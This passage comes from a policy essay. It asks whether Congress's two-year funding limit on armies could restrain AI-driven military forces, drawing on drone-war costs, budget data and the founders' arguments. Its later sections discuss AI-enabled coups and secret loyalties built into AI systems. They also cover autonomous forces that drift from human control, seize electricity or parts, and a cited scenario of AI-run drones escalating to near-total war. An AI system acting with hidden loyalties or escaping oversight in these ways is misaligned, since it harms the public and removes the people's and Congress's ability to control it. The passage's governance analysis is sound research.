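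Lawrence and colleagues reply that two later Supreme Court decisions rule out GAO's theory. The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act itself would be the appropriation, and each 14-day period only an instalment, under the definition in the 2024 consumer-finance case. The Court held in *Clinton v. City of New York* that legislative action must pass both chambers and go to the president. An automatic renewal does neither, so it cannot count as a new law.

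Neither decision depended on the two-year clause, so a court could still distinguish them. But Lawrence and colleagues have the better argument, because GAO's theory would leave the clause with almost no effect. If Congress passed the bill in 2027 and army funding lapsed in 2031, the army could continue under a vote by members who had since left. Congress could also fund any army permanently by dividing the funding into two-week periods.

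Lawrence and colleagues suggest leaving armies out of the automatic funding. They would also accept a clause that kept the rest of the law in force if a court struck down the military part. Leaving armies out fits the Constitution well, but it would be hard to defend in public, because soldiers could go unpaid while most civil servants received their wages. Congress could instead make the automatic funding expire within two years. This would protect the armed forces from a short lapse, and each new Congress would still have to decide whether to continue the automatic funding.

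### The request for autonomous weapons

The largest recent attempt to use long-term funding for autonomous weapons came in the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received for fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The group develops and buys drones, along with software to run many of them together. It took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to field thousands of cheap drones.

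That comparison somewhat exaggerates the increase, because the group had another source of money. A speaker at a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) mentioned "significant funding" that Congress had already given the group through reconciliation.

The Pentagon put only $1 billion of the new request in its ordinary budget and asked for the other $53.6 billion through another reconciliation bill. The acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said one reason was more flexibility about when to commit the money. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year investment". A Defense One commentary, *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), says the group would have up to five years to commit it. If Congress counted the years as it did in 2025, the money would be available until September 2031, after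 two more congressional elections and a presidential one.

One practical reason for the longer period, according to the commentary, is that the group did not have enough lawyers, contracting officers and managers to commit $54.6 billion in a year. A short deadline might also have forced it to buy drones that would soon be obsolete. These concerns are reasonable, but Congress could address them by giving the group less money at first and more as it grew, which would also give later Congresses a say.

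The Pentagon requested the whole $53.6 billion as research money, which GAO considers exempt from the two-year limit. But the plan included $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and encourage manufacturers to produce more. Another $4.3 billion was for "force generation", which covers personnel, exercises and the upkeep needed to operate the machines. Since the clause restricts money by its use, five-year funding for the people who run the drones could break the limit even under GAO's reading. The government could answer that the group is not an army, because it serves all the armed forces and some of its machines are boats.

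The same request included $46.0 billion for AI computing, with a stated preference for government-owned infrastructure. The Pentagon wanted $33.7 billion of this for procurement and $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance. Under GAO's reading, the two-year limit applies only to the operation and maintenance money.

Congress had not provided the $53.6 billion by autumn. The Congressional Research Service reports that both armed services committees and the House Appropriations Committee supported the $1 billion in the ordinary budget. The larger sum needed a separate reconciliation bill, and Breaking Defense found in September that Congress was not advancing one. The Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed restricting the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports.

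The group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said in September that he did not know whether he would get the full amount, and worried that the programme would lose momentum if it got nothing. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), $1 billion would still be more than four times the previous year's funding, though less than 2 per cent of the original plan. Start-up money for a new Autonomous Warfare Command was to come from the same doubtful bill, according to Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026).

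In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft of the annual defence bill and criticized the Pentagon for relying on reconciliation. The committee recommended about $92 billion more than the ordinary request for priorities including munitions and drones, but kept the total almost exactly what the president had requested. The bill was still a draft, so Congress had not settled the group's funding.

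The yearly process has therefore slowed a very large purchase of autonomous weapons, but the committee did not share Hamilton's stated concern about a danger to liberty. It complained that one-time money was too unreliable for manufacturers and that the armed forces needed steady yearly funding. Yearly funding would bring the drones back under a regular vote, but the committee wanted that vote to support a larger and more dependable programme.

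Some senators worried about control of the weapons. At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than it had anticipated in its main policy on such weapons. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating".

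The Pentagon might still buy the drones if the reconciliation bill fails. Michael said in June that it might give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Congress would normally have to approve a change that large, but it would be choosing between two kinds of weapon within a budget it already meant to pass.

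## What does an AI force still need money for after it has been bought?

A vote on new money can restrain an AI force only if the force needs new money. The force doesn't have to pay its machines, and pay is the US Army's largest expense, but the machines still use electricity, ammunition, spare parts, communications, computing and software. Today's drones also need many people. Without electricity the machines would stop within hours, while a shortage of new computer chips might not matter for years. The effect of refusing new money depends on what the force runs out of first and whether it is fighting at the time.

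### What a human army consumes

The army's funding for fiscal 2026 was about $203.7 billion, according to the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The table compares that year with the request for 2027. Both columns include reconciliation money, which Congress has not yet provided for 2027.

| Account | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
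|---|---|---|
| Personnel | $77.3 billion (38%) | $80.0 billion (32%) |
| Operation and maintenance | $73.2 billion (36%) | $88.9 billion (35%) |
| Procurement | $30.1 billion (15%) | $60.5 billion (24%) |
| Research | $18.2 billion (9%) | $18.7 billion (7%) |
| Construction, housing and other | $4.9 billion (2%) | $4.2 billion (2%) |

The personnel account and the operation and maintenance account made up almost three quarters of the army's money in 2026. The army uses up most of what these accounts buy within the year, so a human army has to keep asking for more money.

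Most of the change in the army's 2027 budget request is in ammunition, rather than a move from soldiers to machines. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* reports that the army wants to raise missile spending from $8 billion to $36.6 billion, an increase that accounts for nearly all the growth in procurement. The army also wants 15,000 more active-duty soldiers. The U.S. Army's *Army budget request aimed at fulfilling War Department priorities* also lists a pay rise of 5 to 7 per cent and $2.5 billion for recruitment and retention.

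An army that replaced every soldier with a machine would save the personnel money. Its savings on operation and maintenance would be harder to estimate, because that account pays for soldiers' training as well as for fuel and repairs, which machines also need.

### Maintaining a machine or replacing it

Operating and support costs make up, on average, about 70 per cent of what a weapon system costs over its life. GAO's *DOD Identified Critical Cost Growth, and the Army Should Take Action* (2026) defines these as the costs of repair parts, maintenance, contract services and personnel. At that average, a system that cost $30 million to develop and buy would need another $70 million to keep in service.

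This is the best official evidence against the claim that a force needs little money once a government has bought it. But the average includes people's wages and covers weapons in regular use. A robot stored in a warehouse would need much less money.

The Pentagon also tends to underestimate these costs. It reviewed 36 systems for fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found critical cost growth in 14 of them, which can mean that the estimate for the rest of a system's life had risen by at least a quarter. GAO notes that Congress has since stopped requiring the Pentagon to include this growth in its reports. Members will therefore know less about the later costs of the weapons they buy.

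Cheap drones have different costs. Most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). Many fly once and explode, so they need almost no maintenance, but the army has to buy more for the next attack. An army can therefore choose between paying for upkeep and paying for replacements, and it pays far less for either if it leaves its machines in storage.

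### Energy and ammunition

A lack of electricity would stop an AI force sooner than any other shortage. A small drone needs its battery recharged or changed after each flight, and Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on 38 interviews, reports that cold weather drains batteries quickly. Without power for charging, most small drones would probably be useless within a day. A data centre would stop at once unless it had generators, which could run it until their fuel ran out.

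Electricity is one of the easiest supplies to get without a new appropriation. The military can buy fuel on credit under the Feed and Forage Act, and a base can generate some of its own power. The 2027 budget request includes money to develop nuclear power for domestic bases. A reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel, so the army would be buying much of a base's electricity in advance. Batteries are harder to replace, because the United States relies heavily on China for them.

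Ammunition would run out next in a major war. A drone that explodes on its target is itself ammunition. Molloy puts Ukraine's average consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month, so a stock of one million would have lasted less than five months. The pace has risen since. Euromaidan Press reports that in June 2026 Russia launched 301,000 first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles, and that Ukraine launched about 50 per cent more. At Ukraine's June rate, a million drones would last a little over two months.

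Enemy fire seems to destroy only a minority of these drones. UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) reports that, by about mid-August 2026, Ukraine said it had neutralized more than 260,000 Russian drones that year. That is fewer than Russia launched in June alone. The two counts may cover different types of drone, and nobody has independently verified the Ukrainian figure, but together the counts suggest that an army uses up most of its drones through its own attacks, jamming and accidents.

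Replacing 450,000 drones a month at $1,000 each would cost about $5.4 billion a year, or 7 per cent of what the US Army spends on personnel. The United States has often bought more expensive drones. The Switchblade, an American model that struggled in Ukraine, costs roughly $100,000, so the same number would cost $540 billion a year. Steckler quotes one manufacturer as saying that drones cost a hundred times more to build in the United States because American weapons makers face limits on Chinese parts. A commander could afford to stockpile a large reserve of cheap Ukrainian-style drones, but not that many Switchblades.

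### Spare parts and repair

The F-35 fighter shows what can happen when a military buys complicated machines without enough money for upkeep. It has a human pilot, but like an autonomous machine it depends on software and specialized parts. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the share of time an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 to 44 per cent, and the share of time it could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 per cent, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials partly blamed software delays, scarce parts and corrosion for the latest drop.

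Programme officials told GAO that they and the armed services had bought more jets early on instead of building enough repair capacity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* puts the cost of fixing the problem at up to $13.7 billion over five years.

The decline took four years, while spending on upkeep was rising. A complete stop in funding would presumably do more damage, but probably not all at once. Mechanics can take parts from broken machines to keep others working, so a large fleet is partly its own supply of spares.

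Simple equipment can wear out much sooner. A company representative told Steckler that the catapults used to launch medium-sized and larger drones in Ukraine reliably break after about twenty launches. A unit with five catapults and no spare parts would get about 100 launches, enough for perhaps a few days of heavy fighting or a year of occasional patrols. For ground robots, War on the Rocks recommends standard parts and repair close to the front, so that units can return vehicles to service quickly.

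### Communications

A supplier can cut off communications faster than it can cut off parts. In late 2025 Russian forces began fitting cheap attack drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. One of these drones, the Molniya, has an average range of 30 kilometres, but with Starlink, Russian operators used it in strikes up to 100 kilometres behind the front.

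SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink on 1 February 2026. Three weeks later, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) judged that the block was already weakening Russia's attacks on distant supply lines, but did not expect the attacks nearer the front to stop. Russian forces were turning to mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another, and looking for a substitute for Starlink.

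An army can protect itself against such a cut-off by making its machines less dependent on a radio link. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Others carry a guidance module that lets them continue towards a chosen target after losing contact. One Ukrainian company sells such a module for about $300. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Better autonomy would remove much of the power that a communications company now has over a drone force.

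### Computing

Once an army has bought a drone with its own processor, it pays nothing more for computing until the chip fails or it wants a better one. But small drones can't carry much computing power or a large battery. The best models for spotting objects perform about 30 per cent worse on such small devices than in a laboratory, according to Steckler, and models that reason about what they see are still too slow for combat.

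More capable models have to run in data centres, which is one reason for the Pentagon's large request for AI computing. The electricity for a data centre costs little by military standards. A data centre that drew ten megawatts all year at $100 per megawatt-hour would have a bill of about $8.8 million, roughly what the army spends on 110 active and reserve soldiers. That excludes the chips, buildings and technicians, which may cost much more. Large technology companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, but this is an accounting rule, and many chips may last longer. An army that owned its servers and some spares could probably run them for several years without buying more.

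An army that rents a model is in a weaker position, because the supplier can withdraw the service or forbid certain uses. In May 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin said that all the American armed services used models from the AI company Anthropic, and that the Pentagon had told them to stop within two months. The Cipher Brief reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to terms of service that ruled out battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons. He also said that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted "all lawful use cases", so the Pentagon had other suppliers.

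Steckler's account of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, gives some idea of how much capacity the military would lose if it lost a supplier. An official said that older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. If the military lost Claude and had no replacement, it might fall back to 1,000 a day. That would be a serious loss, but still more than ten times as many targets as the system could process before it had the image-recognition software.

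### Updates as the enemy adapts

Drones that work well one month may fail the next, because the enemy learns how to stop them. A Ukrainian interviewee told Molloy that the technology changes every week. The makers of Ukraine's long-range drones take four to six weeks to make a major modification. In 2023 most small attack drones used two main radio frequencies, but by 2025 such drones used a much wider range, partly to escape jamming. A force that couldn't change its frequencies would soon face jammers that covered all of them.

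AI models also need updating when conditions change. A model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform badly on images of Germany or Russia, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. An enemy can exploit such weaknesses. In one test, US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes or pretending to be trees.

Against a capable enemy, an AI force would probably start to become less effective within weeks if its updates stopped. AI models may increasingly write the new software, which would reduce the need to pay outside programmers. But some changes need new hardware. When Ukrainian manufacturers adopted fibre-optic control, they needed long spools of glass fibre, which at least one company bought from China.

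### The people behind the machines

Today's drone forces still need many people. Steckler says every unmanned system in Ukraine needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. Civilian driverless cars also depend on people. Waymo still uses remote staff to guide its cars through difficult situations, even on roads it has already checked.

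Some of these people now work away from danger. In 2026 Ukraine began expanding a system that lets operators control interceptor drones from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. This saves lives, but the operators still have to be paid.

If Congress stopped paying the people who run a present-day drone force, the soldiers among them might stay for months, as the army did in 1877. Civilian technicians and contractors can leave more easily, and some might quit after a missed payday or two. The force would therefore depend on pay much as a human army does, although fewer people would have to stay for it to remain dangerous.

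### How long would the machines last?

Suppose a force receives no replacements and loses the same share, d, of its remaining machines in every period. After one period it has 1 − d of the original force, and after t periods it has (1 − d)^t. The number of periods until only a share s remains is ln s / ln(1 − d), where ln is the natural logarithm.

The loss rates in the table are assumptions. The first row is for machines in storage, the second for regular use without fighting, and the third for combat.

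| Assumed loss | Left after two years | Time until half remain | Time until a quarter remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 90% | 13.5 years | 27 years |
| 10% a year | 81% | 6.6 years | 13.2 years |
| 10% a month | 8% | 6.6 months | 13.2 months |

The F-35's record gives the middle row some support. The share of jets able to fly their missions fell from 67 to 44 per cent in four years, which is equivalent to losing about 10 per cent of the working fleet each year. The comparison is rough, because some of the jets that couldn't fly their missions were new and waiting for software.

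Buying more machines than a task requires would make a force last longer. If a commander needs 1,000 robots and has 2,000, half can fail before there is a shortage. If 5 per cent of the remaining robots fail each year, that takes 13.5 years. Buying 4,000 would extend the time to 27 years, and each further doubling of the number would add another 13.5.

Relying on a surplus works much less well in combat. To have 1,000 robots left after two years of losing 10 per cent a month, a commander would have to start with about 12,500. If the robots were in storage, about 1,110 would be enough, so a modest surplus could carry an idle force through the whole period of the two-year clause.

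The model leaves out several things that could matter. Batteries and other parts may fail faster as they age, so the losses might start slowly and then speed up. A software fault or the end of a satellite service could also disable thousands of machines on the same day. The model doesn't suit drones that explode on their targets, because an army uses up a certain number of those each month, however many it has left. A commander could make the stock of these drones last longer by attacking less often.

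### Fighting an enemy or guarding a building

Much of the evidence for high running costs comes from wars between well-armed opponents. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports one Ukrainian officer as saying that, in some conditions, ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. The causes were Russian drones and rough terrain. A robot guarding a ministry or patrolling a paved street in its own country would rarely face either.

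A robot policing civilians would still need electricity and occasional repairs, but it might never use its ammunition. It could use the local mobile network, and most civilians have no equipment for jamming its signals. It would also need fewer updates than a robot fighting a war, because the streets and buildings around it change slowly.

Drones may be able to intimidate people without using weapons. One of Molloy's interviewees said the sound of even an unarmed drone creates fear, because people assume they are about to die. A government could fly the same drones over a city every evening and lose very few. If it had bought twice as many as it needed and lost 10 per cent a year, it could keep up the flights without buying more for over six years, the length of three Congresses.

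Using an AI force against civilians might not be so easy. Daily flights wear out motors and batteries much faster than storage does. People who opposed the government could damage the machines or learn to deceive them, perhaps with tricks as simple as the Marines' cardboard boxes. If a large part of the population resisted, the losses might come closer to those of a war. Molloy points out that flying drones can't hold ground, and controlling a city would probably take ground robots or people who could enter buildings and make arrests. Still, an AI force may be cheapest to use against civilians, which is the use the founders feared most.

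### Paymasters and suppliers

A commander of machines could do without the regular money that soldiers' wages require. Machines have no families to support and do not go home when they are not paid. They also do not desert, whereas John Churchill and some of James II's other officers and men deserted him while he still had money to pay them. A commander could buy many of the machines' supplies years in advance, including batteries, spare parts, servers and a permanent copy of an AI model, but could not secure soldiers' loyalty that way.

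But advanced machines may depend more than soldiers do on particular suppliers. Soldiers can eat whatever food they find, and Hamilton's critics expected an army to seize its supplies from the people around it. An army can't get specialized processors that way. Molloy reports that drone makers depend almost totally on China for some components, including magnets, motors and processors. An executive who builds unmanned ships told Steckler that only two or three companies in the world make some of the products he needs.

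The two views mostly concern different periods. An AI force with full warehouses could operate without new money for longer than an unpaid army could be expected to. But once it ran out of a part it could not make or replace, it might fail more completely than the army would, because loyalty and improvisation would not make the machines work.

It is less clear how much this dependence would help Congress. A supplier might keep delivering on credit, or a president might force it to. A foreign government might provide the parts for its own reasons. Some supplies would be easier to seize than a specialized processor. One Ukrainian interviewee described modifying a Mavic, a Chinese consumer drone, to fly 15 kilometres out and back. Chinese drones make up about 90 per cent of the American commercial market, so a commander who ran short could take many similar machines from shops and businesses.

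Suppliers can also refuse when the government is willing to pay. Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms even though the Pentagon had money for its models, and SpaceX cut off Russian users without any vote in Russia's parliament. Private companies made both decisions, and they could have decided differently.

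## Would the founders' argument still hold for an army of machines?

Hamilton's argument for the two-year clause assumed an army of soldiers who needed pay and food. If machines replaced the soldiers, his two legal premises would still hold, though they might cover less of the army's budget. The change would do more to weaken his predictions that an opposition would raise the alarm, that a dangerous army would grow slowly, and that it would disband without money. It would also remove soldiers' ability to refuse an order, a safeguard he never listed.

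### The vote and the ban on permanent funds

Congress must vote on army money in public at least once every two years, and it cannot give the executive permanent funds for an army. These rules apply to machines as well as soldiers, but only to the spending the clause covers. GAO reads the clause as covering spending on personnel and on operation and maintenance, which made up 74 per cent of the army's funding in fiscal 2026.

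Suppose the army dismissed nine tenths of its soldiers and spent their pay on machines, while its operation and maintenance costs stayed the same. The share of its budget subject to the two-year limit would drop to about 40 per cent. If the limit covers only pay, the share would drop from 38 per cent to less than 4 per cent. Under the broad reading, which counts weapons as support, nearly all of the budget would remain subject to the limit.

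Even the broad reading leaves a gap, because buying durable machines can have some of the same effect as permanent funding. Although Congress cannot promise a president ten years of soldiers' pay, it can buy robots that last ten years, as long as the army signs the contract within two. Later Congresses could refuse to buy more robots, but the president would still have the first ones. Muskets also lasted a long time, but each one needed a soldier whom Congress had to keep paying.

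### What could the opposition see?

Hamilton expected the party out of power to attack the majority whenever the army's money came up. The Trump administration expects this too. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) praised reconciliation for keeping defence increases from being "taken hostage by Democrats". The Pentagon asked for $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion request through that procedure, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Reconciliation stops the minority in the Senate from blocking a bill, but Hamilton's prediction depends only on the minority objecting in public, which it can still do.

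A budget debate reveals much less about how the machines will behave. Members of Congress who vote for a billion dollars' worth of drones learn the price and perhaps the number, but they may not learn whose orders the drones will accept or what the software will treat as a target. Programmers already on the military's payroll could change either one later without new money.

Members may also have trouble finding out afterwards what happened. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, warns that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee military AI, and that much of the work is secret. The companies that supply the models may know little more, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

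People inside the government have often filled this gap. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, list the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that came to light because employees or officers spoke up. They expect the government to build AI systems that keep its secrets, which could tempt officials to give those systems the most controversial work. Every soldier in a company of a hundred is a possible witness, but only a handful of human commanders may know what a hundred drones did.

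Machines could also make the opposition better informed. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they leave records automatically and often write out their reasoning, and other AI systems could search both for suspicious behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could send updates to congressional committees as they work. With these records, an opposition party could know far more about an army than anyone in Congress did in 1787. But the executive would control the records, so Congress would probably need to pass a law guaranteeing its access before it had a reason to suspect anything.

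### How fast could the force grow?

Hamilton thought that an army would need several increases over several elections to become dangerous, and that people would notice its size. He wrote that they could not "be long deceived". This was reasonable when an army grew by recruiting soldiers. An AI force can grow in several other ways, some of them much faster. The entries below are inferences about what each method would require.

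| Method | What limits the speed | New money | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting soldiers | Finding and training willing people | Pay for every recruit | Advertising, crowded barracks, families |
| Building machines | Factories and parts | The full purchase price | Budget requests and contracts |
| Converting civilian machines | Access to the machines and their software | Little, if the government seizes them | Owners who lose their machines |
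| Copying an AI model | Processors to run the copies | Little, if the army has spare processors | Possibly nothing |
| Updating a fleet already in service | Writing and testing the software | Little | Possibly nothing until the fleet acts |

Building machines still looks somewhat like the growth Hamilton had in mind, because it is visible. The Pentagon made its $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in a public budget. Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) that this was apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, and expected it to attract scrutiny. But one reconciliation bill could have supplied almost all of this money at once, without the series of elections that Hamilton counted on.

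The figure is also hard to interpret. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together all the department's unmanned programmes, including training and upkeep, for the first time. Some of the increase therefore came from moving existing work under a new heading. The department could also make growth look smaller by spreading programmes across separate headings.

Copying a model can make an army's existing machines much more useful without adding new ones. An army with 10,000 drones and 500 trained pilots can fly only a fraction of the drones at once. If it develops a model that flies as well as a pilot, it can install a copy on every drone with a suitable processor. The budget still lists 10,000 drones, but the army can fly perhaps twenty times as many at once as before.

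An update to machines already in service is the hardest kind of military growth for Congress to notice. Suppose Congress buys robots to guard supply depots abroad, and a later president has them reprogrammed to patrol American cities. The president would have acquired a domestic force without buying more robots or recruiting soldiers. Members of Congress could have renewed the funding in good faith each time, believing it was for guards. The update might fail, since a robot that guards a depot well may be bad at handling a crowd, but the update could also be tested in secret.

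An army's size may in any case be a poor warning of a coup. Hamilton was thinking of a force large enough to hold down a continent, but a much smaller one might be enough to seize a capital. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

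### Losing the money and keeping the machines

When an appropriation lapses, officials lose the power to make new commitments with it. The lapse does not repeal the laws that created the force or make using the force a crime. In 1877 the army went almost five months without an appropriation, but it remained lawful and still had orders to carry out.

The difference matters more for machines because so much of their cost comes at the start. Suppose the army buys a drone in 2026 and charges its battery on 30 September 2027, a few hours before funding lapses. On 1 October, the army cannot sign a contract for spare batteries unless an exception applies, but the lapse itself does not forbid a commander to fly the drone. Recharging it will add to the base's electricity bill, though the army can buy fuel on credit and generate some power itself.

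In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, research director of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a separate rule that would bar the executive from using AI in certain sensitive functions, possibly including domestic military deployments, unless Congress had approved it. Officials who deliberately broke the rule would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe compares the rule with the Antideficiency Act, but that act concerns spending more than Congress has provided, while the proposed rule would apply even to a system that the government had fully paid for.

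A ban on using a force is harder to obtain than a lapse in its funding, because the ban has to become law. In May 2007 President George W. Bush vetoed a funding bill partly because it would have limited the military's role in Iraq. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit U.S. Military Operations in Iraq*, the House voted 222 to 203 to override the veto, well short of the two thirds required. Bush also called the bill an unconstitutional intrusion on his powers as commander in chief, and a later president could make the same objection to limits on robots.

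Congress sometimes combines the two methods by forbidding the military to spend money on a particular activity, as it did with the bombing of Cambodia. That ban worked even though the Air Force already owned the aircraft, because every mission needed fuel and a paid crew. A similar ban would still cover drone operators' wages and repair contracts, but it would cover less spending as machines became cheaper to run and needed fewer people. A government lawyer might even argue that launching a fully autonomous drone with a charged battery involves no spending at all.

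For now, the executive branch sets the main American rules on autonomous weapons through a Defense Department directive, which Forethought notes the government could withdraw at any time. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The president is at the top of that chain, so a machine that followed it perfectly would keep working for a president whose army Congress had refused to fund.

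The machines could also come from private sources. Story describes a law of 1798 that let the president accept companies of volunteers who had armed, clothed and equipped themselves. Congress passed it because it expected a war with France. If Congress gave a president similar permission to accept machines, a wealthy supporter or a technology company could provide a force without any appropriation to buy it.

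### Soldiers who can refuse

Hamilton's premise about supplies also depends on what soldiers choose to do. An unpaid soldier has to decide whether to stay, and even a paid one can desert, as many of James II's men did. Hamilton had no reason to state this, because every army he knew consisted of people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government cannot antagonize its soldiers and police too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they may then overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. AI could weaken this dependence on people by doing the work of soldiers and police.

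Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the argument to coups. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate with them, and advanced AI could remove much of that need. They identify three main dangers: leaders could have AI systems built to be loyal to them personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities for itself. Personal loyalty is the closest to Hamilton's problem of a president with an army. Secret loyalty creates a problem he did not consider, since Congress could fund a force without knowing whom it would obey.

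O'Keefe and colleagues add a reason why people resist. A soldier or official who breaks the law for one president may face prosecution under the next, a threat that would not deter a machine. Alan Rozenshtein, one of those colleagues, had argued earlier in a lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), that the real constraint on presidential power has always been practical rather than constitutional. If he is right, automation could greatly strengthen a president without changing any law.

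The best recent example comes from South Korea, where President Yoon sent soldiers against the National Assembly in 2024. Prosecutors say he ordered them to break into the building and open fire if necessary. According to Lawfare, civilians gathered to block the soldiers, and a legislator grabbed the barrel of one soldier's rifle and shouted "Shame on you!" Forethought reports that several commanders refused orders and thinks their refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

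The case supports the argument, but it also shows that people are an unreliable safeguard. At least three generals appear to have helped plan the operation, and the confrontation could have ended differently with other soldiers or if anyone had fired a shot. Davidson and the others need only the weaker claim that a plotter who depends on many people is more likely to fail than one who depends on few.

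Refusal can also be dangerous. Graham Parsons has argued that political neutrality may sometimes require American officers to resist even lawful orders from elected leaders. Smith (2025) argued against this view in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*. Officers who felt free to resist a president might also feel free to resist a Congress that voted to disband their army, which is close to what Brutus feared. An AI force would have fewer officers who could do this, so the danger would come mainly from the people who controlled its software.

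Some leaders may find obedient machines attractive for this reason. An essay in War on the Rocks links the purges of senior Chinese officers to the leadership's distrust of human commanders, and interprets China's interest in military AI as a hope that machines will make up for the commanders it distrusts. Yet the army's newspaper published 153 articles in 2025 asserting that the human commander has final authority over AI operations, up from 45 in 2018. These articles are evidence of official doctrine more than of practice. A commander's authority over machines also does not restore the ordinary soldier's chance to refuse.

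Developers could try to build refusal into the machines. Anthropic has published a "constitution" meant to shape how its model Claude behaves. It compares Claude's refusal to help with an illegitimate seizure of power to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), an article critical of the company, points out that the document does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Defense Department. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an enemy might exploit a built-in limit. If a robot will not fire at anyone who looks like a peaceful protester, enemy soldiers will have a reason to pose as protesters.

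### What would happen if Congress refused the money?

The effect of a refusal depends on who controls the machines and on how they were meant to respond.

Suppose a president keeps an obedient AI force running after Congress has let its funding expire. The lapse would make new contracts unlawful unless an exception applied, show the public that the president was defying Congress, and give technicians and suppliers a good reason to stop work. An official who spent money anyway could face prosecution, though the president might promise a pardon. None of this would stop a machine that already had power, parts and instructions. Congress would be relying on the people still needed to run the force to stop work, or on its supplies to run out, so withholding money would be much more useful before the president had a complete force than afterwards.

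A force that had drifted from human direction would pose a different problem. Military competition gives governments some reason to take this risk. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, armies want weapons that can keep fighting after losing contact with their human controllers. In a more extreme scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments hand control of tens of millions of drones to AI systems because people cannot coordinate so many. Leaders also write threats into the drones' instructions to appear tough, then find the threats hard to withdraw without looking weak. The scenario ends in a war that kills almost everyone. It illustrates what could go wrong and includes no estimate of how likely that is.

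Congress could not stop such a force by withholding money if the force could seize electricity and parts, or obtain money online. Hamilton reported a similar objection about an army that finds its own resources, but here no president would be in charge. A funding cut might still matter while the machines depended on factories run by people. But by then the president and Congress would probably agree on stopping the machines, and ordering suppliers to cut them off would work faster than waiting for money to expire. A president who had replaced soldiers with machines to gain personal power could also be unable to stop them, because few people would be left who could take them back.

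A lawful government could instead build machines that need a valid authorization to operate and return to storage if Congress does not renew it. A funding vote would then control them more reliably than it controlled the soldiers of 1877, who kept working without pay. But the machines would still need a signal indicating whether the vote had passed, and a president who controlled that signal could send a false one.

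Accidental lapses would make such a design risky. Few members of Congress intended the 43-day shutdown of 2025 to disband the army. If all the machines had stopped on its first day, the country could have lost much of its defence over an unrelated dispute. The designers would probably add an exception for emergencies. A president who wanted to keep the machines running would then have a reason to declare an emergency, much as the plotters Hamilton imagined would have invented a foreign danger.

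### Why the vote could still matter

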